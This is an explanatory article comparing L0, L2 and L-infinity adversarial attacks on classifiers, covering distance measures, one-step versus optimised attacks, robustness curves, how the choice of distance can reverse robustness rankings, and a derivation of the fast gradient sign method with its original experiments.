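# Comparing L0, L2 and L-infinity adversarial attacks: one-step, iterative and optimised methods

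## Adversarial examples, distances and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a network may misclassify an altered photograph of a stop sign that a driver would still read correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers, and the same concern applies to malware detectors and speech recognition. Researchers build adversarial examples both to study security and to measure robustness, since a network is not robust if a tiny change can fool it. The measurement depends on how researchers define "tiny" and how thoroughly the attack searches, so evaluations that differ on either point can rank the same classifiers differently.

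### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes a list of n numbers, its features, and returns one of m labels. For a greyscale image, the features are pixel intensities, usually scaled from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 features. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features.

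A neural network processes its input in layers and ends with one score per class, called a logit. A final function, the softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. For example, the softmax turns logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the class with the highest value.

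The loss, written J(x, y), is a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is about 0.42 if the top-scoring class is correct and about 2.32 if the lowest-scoring class is correct. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

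Attacks do this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of n numbers that give the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. This estimate is accurate only close to x, because the slope changes over a longer move.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Here, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call x′ an adversarial example if it lies within some small distance ε of x and the classifier mislabels it. The definition assumes that a change of that size does not alter the true class.

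An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted task cannot be harder in principle. In practice, Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than a single untargeted run. Results also depend on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report each result for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

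In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A transfer attack doesn't need that access. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target model, which often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three distances

Most of the literature measures δ in one of three ways:

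L0(δ) = the number of features i with δᵢ ≠ 0

L2(δ) = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞(δ) = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

L0 counts the features that change, regardless of how far each one moves. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, so all the others can move equally far without increasing the distance.

If an attacker changes a five-feature input x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7) to x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.0, 0.7), the perturbation is δ = (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two features changed, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing both the distance used and the scale of the features. On a 0-to-255 scale, the same change would have an L-infinity distance of 102.

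L0 distance is also ambiguous for colour images, because it can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, as do Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early L0 method, counts each colour value separately. So do Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) in *σ-zero*, whose attack can choose from 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image instead of 1,024 pixels. An attack that changes all three colour values in ten pixels has an L0 distance of 10 under the first convention and 30 under the second. Published L0 figures that do not state their convention are hard to compare, because no fixed factor converts one count to the other. Thirty changed colour values could be spread over anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels. The conventions also describe different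 attackers, since an attacker limited by pixel count can change all three colour values in a pixel without using up more of the limit. Carlini and Wagner doubt that an attacker limited by colour values is a meaningful threat, but they report both counts when they compare their attack with the saliency map attack.

### Number of steps and size of change

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) chose test attacks that included "optimized, unoptimized, one-step and iterative" ones. These terms describe how many times an attack computes a gradient and moves and, separately, whether it tries to make the perturbation small. Four well-known attacks compare on these two properties as follows.

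- The fast gradient sign method is one-step and unoptimised: it computes the gradient once and shifts every feature by the same ε.
- Its iterative version takes many smaller steps with a fresh gradient each time, but it is still unoptimised, because it may use the whole of ε and has no reason to use less.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack is iterative too, and changes a few features at a time until the label flips, without checking afterwards whether fewer would have been enough.
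- The Carlini-Wagner attacks are iterative and optimised: they take thousands of steps and penalise the size of the perturbation throughout.

The saliency map attack keeps the L0 distance fairly low but does not minimise it. Other researchers often describe it as optimised for L0, but "unoptimised" is more accurate. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) state their goal as finding the smallest perturbation that produces the desired output. Their algorithm pursues this goal greedily, picking the features that look best at each step and stopping when it succeeds or reaches a cap on distortion.

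So an iterative attack need not be an optimised one. Optimised attacks are normally iterative, though, because the smallest perturbation for a deep network has no closed formula and attackers have to approach it step by step. Usage also varies. Carlini and colleagues call any attack that follows the gradients of a loss "optimization-based", including attacks not designed to keep δ small.

### The fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems

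Behind the second scale lie two different mathematical problems. A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where ‖δ‖ stands for whichever of the three distances the evaluator has chosen, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. An optimised, or minimum-norm, attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

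*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as opposite ways of settling a trade-off between a confident mistake and a small perturbation. A more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation. A fixed-budget attack may end deep inside the wrong class, whereas a good minimum-norm attack ends just across the boundary. An evaluator learns from a fixed-budget attack whether the classifier failed at one chosen ε, and from a minimum-norm attack a distance at which it fails.

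### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack at a given budget. Benchmarks usually report it at a single conventional budget. For AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives reference budgets on CIFAR-10 of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255, or about 0.03, in L-infinity. The robustness curve instead plots robust accuracy at every budget.

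Minimum distances give the whole curve at once. Let dᵢ be the smallest distance at which an attack fools the classifier on input i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier is wrong before anyone attacks. Then for N inputs

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / N

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five inputs returns L2 distances of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7. Sorting them and sliding ε upwards gives the curve, which drops by a fifth at each distance in the list:

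| Budget ε (L2) | Inputs still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.1 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.1 to just under 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.25 to just under 0.4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.7 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.7 and above | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that minimum-norm attacks have a practical advantage because one run yields the accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets for every model and join the results with straight lines.

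The same list supports other summaries that are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is often defined as one minus robust accuracy, which gives 60% at ε = 0.25. Some papers count only the inputs that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The attack fooled the classifier on two of those four, so the success rate is 50%. The median distance, 0.25, is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. The mean is 0.29, but it would be infinite if the attack failed on any input and the evaluator recorded that failure as an infinite distance, as evaluators commonly do.

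Accuracy at a single threshold doesn't show how accuracy changes as the threshold varies. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the full curve instead. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) then showed that single-threshold comparisons can depend heavily on which threshold and which distance the evaluator picked.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

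A successful attack finds a misclassified input at distance d from the original, so the true minimum distance for the original is at most d. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one. Attacks can therefore overestimate the minimum distance and the robust accuracy, but never underestimate them. More searching can only lower these estimates, provided that the software keeps the best perturbation it has found. *AttackBench* reports that many implementations return the last one instead.

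A weak attack can therefore give a classifier the same robust accuracy as a more robust classifier. In the example above, robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 40%. Suppose a better attack on the same classifier finds distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.22 and 0.35. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is now 20%, so half of the apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the first attack. A different classifier whose true distances were 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7 would also have scored 40% under the first attack, and the score alone would not show which classifier was more robust.

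This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks then succeeded against distilled networks on every image. The choice of software can matter as much. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close their robustness curves came to the best combined result of all the tested attacks, with 100% as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, auto-projected gradient descent scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. An evaluator who used the weaker version would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

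An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so, as Carlini and colleagues point out, no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. A higher reported accuracy means that the attack is broken. A proof that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of given inputs provides a lower bound on robustness. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks, and most published comparisons are between upper bounds.

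Scionis and colleagues use the one-sidedness as a shortcut. They reject a new defence if a low-compute attack already pushes its curve below that of an established defence under a high-compute attack, since further search could only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, so the rejection is safe only if the high-compute attack has come close to that defence's true minimum distances.

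## Why the choice of distance can reverse a comparison

Two evaluators can attack the same pair of classifiers as thoroughly as possible and still disagree about which is more robust if one measures perturbations in L-infinity and the other in L0. This is clearest for linear classifiers, where the minimum distance to an adversarial example has an exact formula, so a weak attack can't be the cause of the disagreement.

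### The distance to a straight boundary

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant b, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A perturbation δ changes this score by exactly w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, however large δ is. The margin m = |s(x)| is the amount of score that the attacker has to remove. (Some authors use "margin" for the distance to the boundary instead.) Suppose that s(x) is positive, and count an attack as successful once it reaches the boundary, where the score is zero. The attacker wants the smallest δ for which

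w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ = −m

Under an L-infinity budget ε, every feature can move by ε. Moving feature i against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and doing this to all the features lowers it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. The score reaches zero when ε‖w‖₁ = m, so

L-infinity distance = m / ‖w‖₁

Under an L2 budget, the best direction is straight towards the boundary, with each feature moving in proportion to its weight. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the drop in score to ‖w‖₂ times the length of δ, and this direction achieves the limit. Therefore

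L2 distance = m / ‖w‖₂

Both formulas divide the margin by the dual norm of the weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w in general as the largest value that |w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| can take when δ has size at most 1, which is the most that one unit of perturbation can change the score. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. An attacker who must keep the total size of the changes small (an L1 limit) should therefore put the entire change into the feature with the largest weight.

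L0 needs separate treatment. It isn't a norm, since halving a perturbation doesn't halve the number of features changed, and so it has no dual. If features could move without limit, changing any one feature with a nonzero weight would be enough, and every linear classifier would have an L0 distance of 1. Real features have limits. If each can move by at most c, the attacker sorts the weights by size and uses the largest first:

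L0 distance = the smallest k for which c × (sum of the k largest |wᵢ|) ≥ m

For an image, the limit differs from pixel to pixel, because a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9. The attacker then ranks pixels by weight multiplied by the change still available. The same limits can raise the true L2 and L-infinity distances above the values in the formulas.

### Two classifiers, three answers

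Classifiers A and B each have 100 features, and each gives the input under attack a margin of 1. Every feature can move by at most 1 in the direction the attacker needs. All of A's weights are 0.1. B has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.

The L2 norm of A's weights is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, and B's is also 1, so both have an L2 distance of 1 / 1 = 1. The L1 norm of A's weights is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which gives an L-infinity distance of 1 / 10 = 0.1. B's L1 norm is 1, so its L-infinity distance is 1. Under L0, each feature that the attacker moves by 1 removes 0.1 from A's score, so an attack on A needs ten such changes, while an attack on B needs one.

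| | Classifier A | Classifier B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| L-infinity distance | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| L0 distance | 10 | 1 | A |

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can fool A but not B, while an attacker who can change five features can fool B but not A. Every distance in the table is the exact minimum, so the reversal comes from the choice of distance. A relies a little on every feature, which makes it weak against small changes to all of them but strong against changes to only a few.

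The possible disagreement grows with the number of features. Among weight vectors with an L2 norm of 1, the L1 norm can be anything from 1 to √n. Two linear classifiers with the same L2 distance can therefore differ in L-infinity distance by a factor of up to 10 with 100 features, 28 with the 784 features of MNIST, and 55 with the 3,072 of CIFAR-10.

Trained linear classifiers behave similarly. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, trained with different penalties on large weights. They drew on a theorem from robust optimisation that training against worst-case perturbations limited in one norm is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. A designer who expects L-infinity attacks should therefore penalise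 the L1 norm, which drives most weights to zero and gives something like B. One who expects an attacker to change few features should penalise the largest weight, which evens the weights out and gives something like A.

Their experiments on spam and malicious PDF files used attacks that alter only a few words or keywords. The classifier with the most even weights lost the least detection performance as the number of alterations grew. They also attacked a handwritten 9 so that the classifiers would read it as an 8. Penalising the largest weight gave better protection when the attacker concentrated the change in a few pixels, and the standard L2 penalty did better against L2 attacks. This comparison uses one displayed digit, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

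In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used pruning to move classifiers from the A end towards the B end. They trained ten linear classifiers to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, then repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. As the weights became sparser, accuracy under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 tended to rise. The average L2 distance stayed level or fell slightly, for example from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round. An evaluator using L-infinity would therefore recommend pruning, but one using L2 would see no benefit.

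Moderate pruning of neural networks was an exception to this pattern, as it improved robustness in both distances. But the ranking did reverse for one network with 98% of its weights removed. It scored 38% under the L-infinity attack, against 27% for the original network, while its average L2 distance was lower, at 1.11 against 1.39.

### Converting a budget from one distance to another

A natural remedy would be to convert one budget into another and compare like with like. The arithmetic for any single perturbation is easy. A change of 0.3 in each of MNIST's 784 pixels has an L-infinity size of 0.3, an L0 size of 784, and an L2 length of

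√(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4

The set of perturbations that a budget allows has a different shape under each distance. An L2 budget of 8.4 is just large enough to include everything that an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows. It also lets an attacker change 70 pixels from black to white, since √70 is about 8.37, whereas the L-infinity budget forbids changing even one pixel that much. To exclude everything that the L-infinity budget forbids, the L2 budget would have to shrink to 0.3, which is 28 times smaller. At any L2 budget between 0.3 and 8.4, each of the two budgets allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

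The extra perturbations matter because some of them change the digit. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, by Niklas Risse and colleagues, measured how close images of different classes are in several datasets. In a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, the smallest distance between two such images was 0.88 in L-infinity and 3.03 in L2. A budget of 0.3 in L-infinity is much too small to turn one of these digits into another, whereas 8.4 in L2 is far more than enough for some of them.

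Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, made the same point with individual MNIST images, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The table compares his closest pairs of different digits with a 4 that remained a 4 after he added random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, the closest pair in L0 | 63 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
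| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in L2 | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in L-infinity | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in L2 distance than some 4s are from 9s. Only L-infinity gives the harmless change a smaller distance than all three changes of digit. Goodfellow used the table to argue mainly against L2, and he conceded that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples. L-infinity would give the worst result, a distance of 1, for a different harmless change, such as one white speck in a corner.

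Dividing one distance formula by the other shows that a linear classifier's L2 distance is exactly ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ times its L-infinity distance. This factor depends on the classifier. It is 10 for A and 1 for B, so an evaluator who uses the same factor for both misjudges at least one of them.

A classifier that resists every perturbation up to ε in L-infinity also resists every perturbation up to ε in L2, because a perturbation's L2 length is never less than its L-infinity size. *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, by Christina Göpfert and colleagues, therefore points out that robustness in L-infinity is enough to establish robustness in the other norms. This helps little in practice, because evaluators use much larger values of ε for L2. Resistance at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in L-infinity guarantees resistance up to 0.03 in L2, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. In the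 other direction, resistance at 0.5 in L2 guarantees resistance only up to 0.5 / √3,072, or about 2.3/255, in L-infinity.

### What robustness curves show

Göpfert and colleagues plotted the share of inputs that an attacker can fool, which is one minus robust accuracy, against the budget in L1, L2 and L-infinity. One of their examples, which resembles A and B, uses data described in an earlier paper, with one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones. A classifier that averages the weak features is accurate but fragile in L-infinity, while one that uses only the strong feature is less accurate but resists any L-infinity budget below 1. For the second classifier all three curves coincide, as they would for B, because a single weight of 1 has the same size in every norm.

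They then proved that for any linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. This follows from the distance formulas. The classifier applies the same weights to every input, so switching norms multiplies every distance by the same factor, and the same inputs fail first under all three norms.

Curved boundaries remove that restriction. Göpfert and colleagues used a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and placed points inside and outside it, all at an L2 distance of 1. Under L2, the failure rate jumps from zero to 100% at a single budget. Under L1 and L-infinity, it climbs in steps, because the points lie at various distances in those norms. Near a horizontal stretch of boundary, the L-infinity distance is about the same as the L2 distance, while near a diagonal stretch it can be smaller by a factor of up to √2. A deep network's boundary also bends, so its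 conversion factor, unlike a linear model's, can differ from input to input, and changing the distance measure can alter which of the network's inputs look vulnerable.

Even for linear classifiers, stretching can change how two curves compare. Risse and colleagues drew an example in which the curves of two linear classifiers cross in L2 but not in L-infinity. The same can happen with only two test inputs. Suppose their L2 distances are 0.1 and 0.4 for classifier C, and 0.2 and 0.3 for classifier D. At a budget of 0.15, C has a robust accuracy of 50% and D has 100%. At 0.35, C still has 50% and D has 0%. If C has even weights like A's and D has a single weight like B's, C's distances shrink to 0.01 and 0.04 in L-infinity and D's stay at 0.2 and 0.3, so C is not ahead at any budget.

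The main experiments by Risse and colleagues used small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained and published. They estimated the L2 curves with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the L-infinity curves with projected gradient descent, an iterative fixed-budget attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at three L-infinity budgets was as follows:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
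|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, which is too small a gap to mean much because every entry is an upper bound from one attack. But adversarial training also goes from five points ahead of the robust-loss network to 19 points behind, and that change is much harder to attribute to the attack. All three budgets are within the range used in published evaluations. Of 22 robustness papers checked from three recent conferences, 12 reported results at only one budget.

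Changing the distance also reversed the ranking of two networks. At 2/255 in L-infinity, a network with margin regularisation and adversarial training for L2 was more robust than the network regularised for several norms. At 0.1 in L2, also a typical budget, it was less robust. The distance a training method targeted was not a reliable guide to robustness in that distance either, because the same method gave better curves in both distances when it targeted L-infinity than when it targeted L2.

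Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. The construction is artificial, but it shows that testing a few well-chosen budgets is not guaranteed to reveal the whole ranking.

A full curve does not show which part of it matters. Risse and colleagues suggest using the distance between classes as a guide. For German traffic signs, the closest two images from different classes are 0.07 apart in L-infinity, compared with 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for MNIST. A classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, because the image midway between the two is then within the budget of both images and can have only one label. Risse and colleagues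 place this threshold at the full distance. For the traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255, barely above the budget that CIFAR-10 evaluations routinely use.

### Do these distances track human perception?

Evaluators often justify a budget by saying that people would not notice the change, or would at least still give the image the same label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

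Two images can look alike without being a small distance apart, because a slight rotation or shift changes nearly every pixel but leaves the picture looking the same. In two examples from earlier work, the transformed CIFAR-10 images had L2 distances of at least 15.83 and L-infinity distances of at least 0.87 from the originals.

To show that it is not sufficient, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, and images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. For the L0 study, a member of the team made the last group by hand in a photo editor, changing about 4.5% of the pixels in each digit. For the other two studies, an algorithm made these images by lowering a standard measure of visual similarity while keeping the distance fixed.

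| Study | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give the share of labels that participants got right. The L0 result is the most damaging, because the saliency map attack needed to change about as many pixels (4.9% on average) to fool the network. No pixel-count budget could have allowed that attack while excluding the hand-made digits. The CIFAR-10 results depend more on the budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget today and exceeds the 3.61 that separates the closest pair of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets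 might make it impossible to fool people, though these budgets might also exclude successful attacks on the network.

Distance can also be a poor guide to visibility at the usual budgets. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two ways of altering street photographs to protect privacy, both limited to 8/255 in L-infinity. One produced 7.7 times the perceptual distance of the other, measured by a neural network trained to judge visual similarity, because it altered 99.3% of the pixels instead of 61.3%. Some researchers therefore match budgets by eye. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical examples and voted on what counted as imperceptible. The resulting budgets were 16/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and a single changed pixel or feature in L0. The vote shows only that these budgets were comparable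 in visibility to those six people on those images.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raises a different objection and argues that most real attackers have no reason to keep a change small. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it.

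Defenders of these distances mostly accept both criticisms. Goodfellow calls the small-perturbation setting a "toy game" for labelling test points without anyone having to look at them. If the budget is small enough, a perturbed image keeps the original's label, so on this view visibility doesn't matter. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited" but value its precision, since an attack can refute a claim of robustness up to 1.5 in L2. An attack within 0.1 in L-infinity might not refute that claim, because on MNIST its L2 length could be as much as 2.8. Carlini and colleagues add that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise describe this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient, and say it makes quantitative comparisons possible.

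The reply works as long as changes within the budget don't change the correct label. Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits are a counterexample for L0. People read the edited digits differently, so a classifier that keeps the old labels is not robust in any useful sense. The reply also justifies each distance only as a separate test, so it is no reason to expect a classifier that passes in L-infinity to pass in L0.

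### Matching the distance to the data

The choice of distance is easiest when the features restrict the attacker. Many malware detectors use features that are 1 if a program has some property, such as permission to send text messages, and 0 if it doesn't. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) points out that any change to such data has an L-infinity size of 1, whether it alters one feature or a thousand. L0 counts the altered features. With 0/1 features, the L1 size equals this count and the L2 length is its square root, so L0, L1 and L2 always rank perturbations in the same order. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) limits attacks on Android malware by L1, allowing up to 30 changes among about a million features.

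Spam is similar, because a spammer wants to alter few words and keep the message readable. In photographs, changing a few pixels drastically leaves visible specks, so Demontis and colleagues expect attackers to prefer small changes to many pixels, which favours L2 or L-infinity.

For malware, even a suitable distance covers only part of the problem, because the altered program still has to run and do its damage. The Android study therefore let attackers add features but not remove them, and Demontis and colleagues did the same with keywords in PDF files. An attacker who can add harmless content freely may have little reason to limit the number of changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether the program evades detection while keeping its malicious behaviour, whatever the size of the change.

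## The fast gradient sign method and its epsilon sweep

The fast gradient sign method applies the L-infinity calculation for linear classifiers to neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to support their claim that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models. If so, an attack designed for a linear model should also work on a neural network. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

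Their argument starts with linear classifiers, where the effect of changing every feature by ε grows with the number of features, although the L-infinity size of the change stays the same. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1, a change of 0.01 per feature moves the score by 0.01 with 10 features and by 0.78 with the 784 features of MNIST.

### Deriving the step

A network's loss is not linear in its input, but it is nearly linear close to x. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation,

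J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can't change the first term. The rest is a weighted sum, as in a linear classifier, so the largest rise again comes from moving every feature by the full ε, here in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε × sign(g)

where the sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, which again involves the dual norm of L-infinity. The attacker then clips any feature that has left the range from 0 to 1. The clipped step is still the best one for the linear approximation, because each feature has moved as far as its own limits allow. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

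Under an L2 budget, the same approximation gives

δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂

with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call this version the fast gradient method, since it no longer uses the sign. Clipping can make it suboptimal, because the length removed from one feature could have gone to another.

Suppose an image has four features, x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7), and the gradient is g = (4, −2, 2, −1). Then ‖g‖₁ = 9 and ‖g‖₂ = √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. With ε = 0.1, the sign step has an L2 length of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, so the table compares it with an L2 step of that length.

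| | Sign step, ε = 0.1 | L2 step, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation δ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, −0.04) |
| Altered input x′ | (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.36, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66) |
| L-infinity size | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| L2 length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted rise in loss | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |

The L2 step raises the predicted loss more than a sign step of the same length because it mostly changes the first feature, but that change would exceed an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The sign step changes the first and fourth features by the same amount, although the first has four times the effect.

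### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method at one value of ε per dataset. They mainly used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The last column of the table below gives the average confidence in the wrong labels, where they reported it.

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
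| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Average of twelve maxout networks | 0.25 | 91.1% | |
| MNIST | Generative model (a deep Boltzmann machine) | 0.25 | 97.5% | |
| MNIST | Radial basis function network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Maxout network with adversarial training | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

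They also made GoogLeNet label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with ε = 0.007, a well-known example that Inkawhich (2018) describes in *Adversarial Example Generation*. The values of ε in these experiments use different scales. The MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 there is not comparable with today's 8/255. GoogLeNet's 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's own scale.

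An ε of 0.25 is large for MNIST, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and people could still read the digits. Unlike the other models, the radial basis function network was not highly confident in its mistakes. It responds strongly only near particular points, so its confidence fell from 60.6% on ordinary test images to almost nothing on the adversarial images it got wrong. This fits the claim that linear behaviour causes confident errors, although the network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images.

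The direction of the change mattered more than its size. Adversarial training on the attack's outputs reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random changes increase the loss through some features and decrease it through others, so their effects mostly cancel.

That last figure implies a robust accuracy of 82.1%, but the test used the same attack as the training, which Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to overestimate robustness. In Goodfellow and colleagues' own results, adversarial examples computed on the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly higher than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct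 attack missed some adversarial examples.

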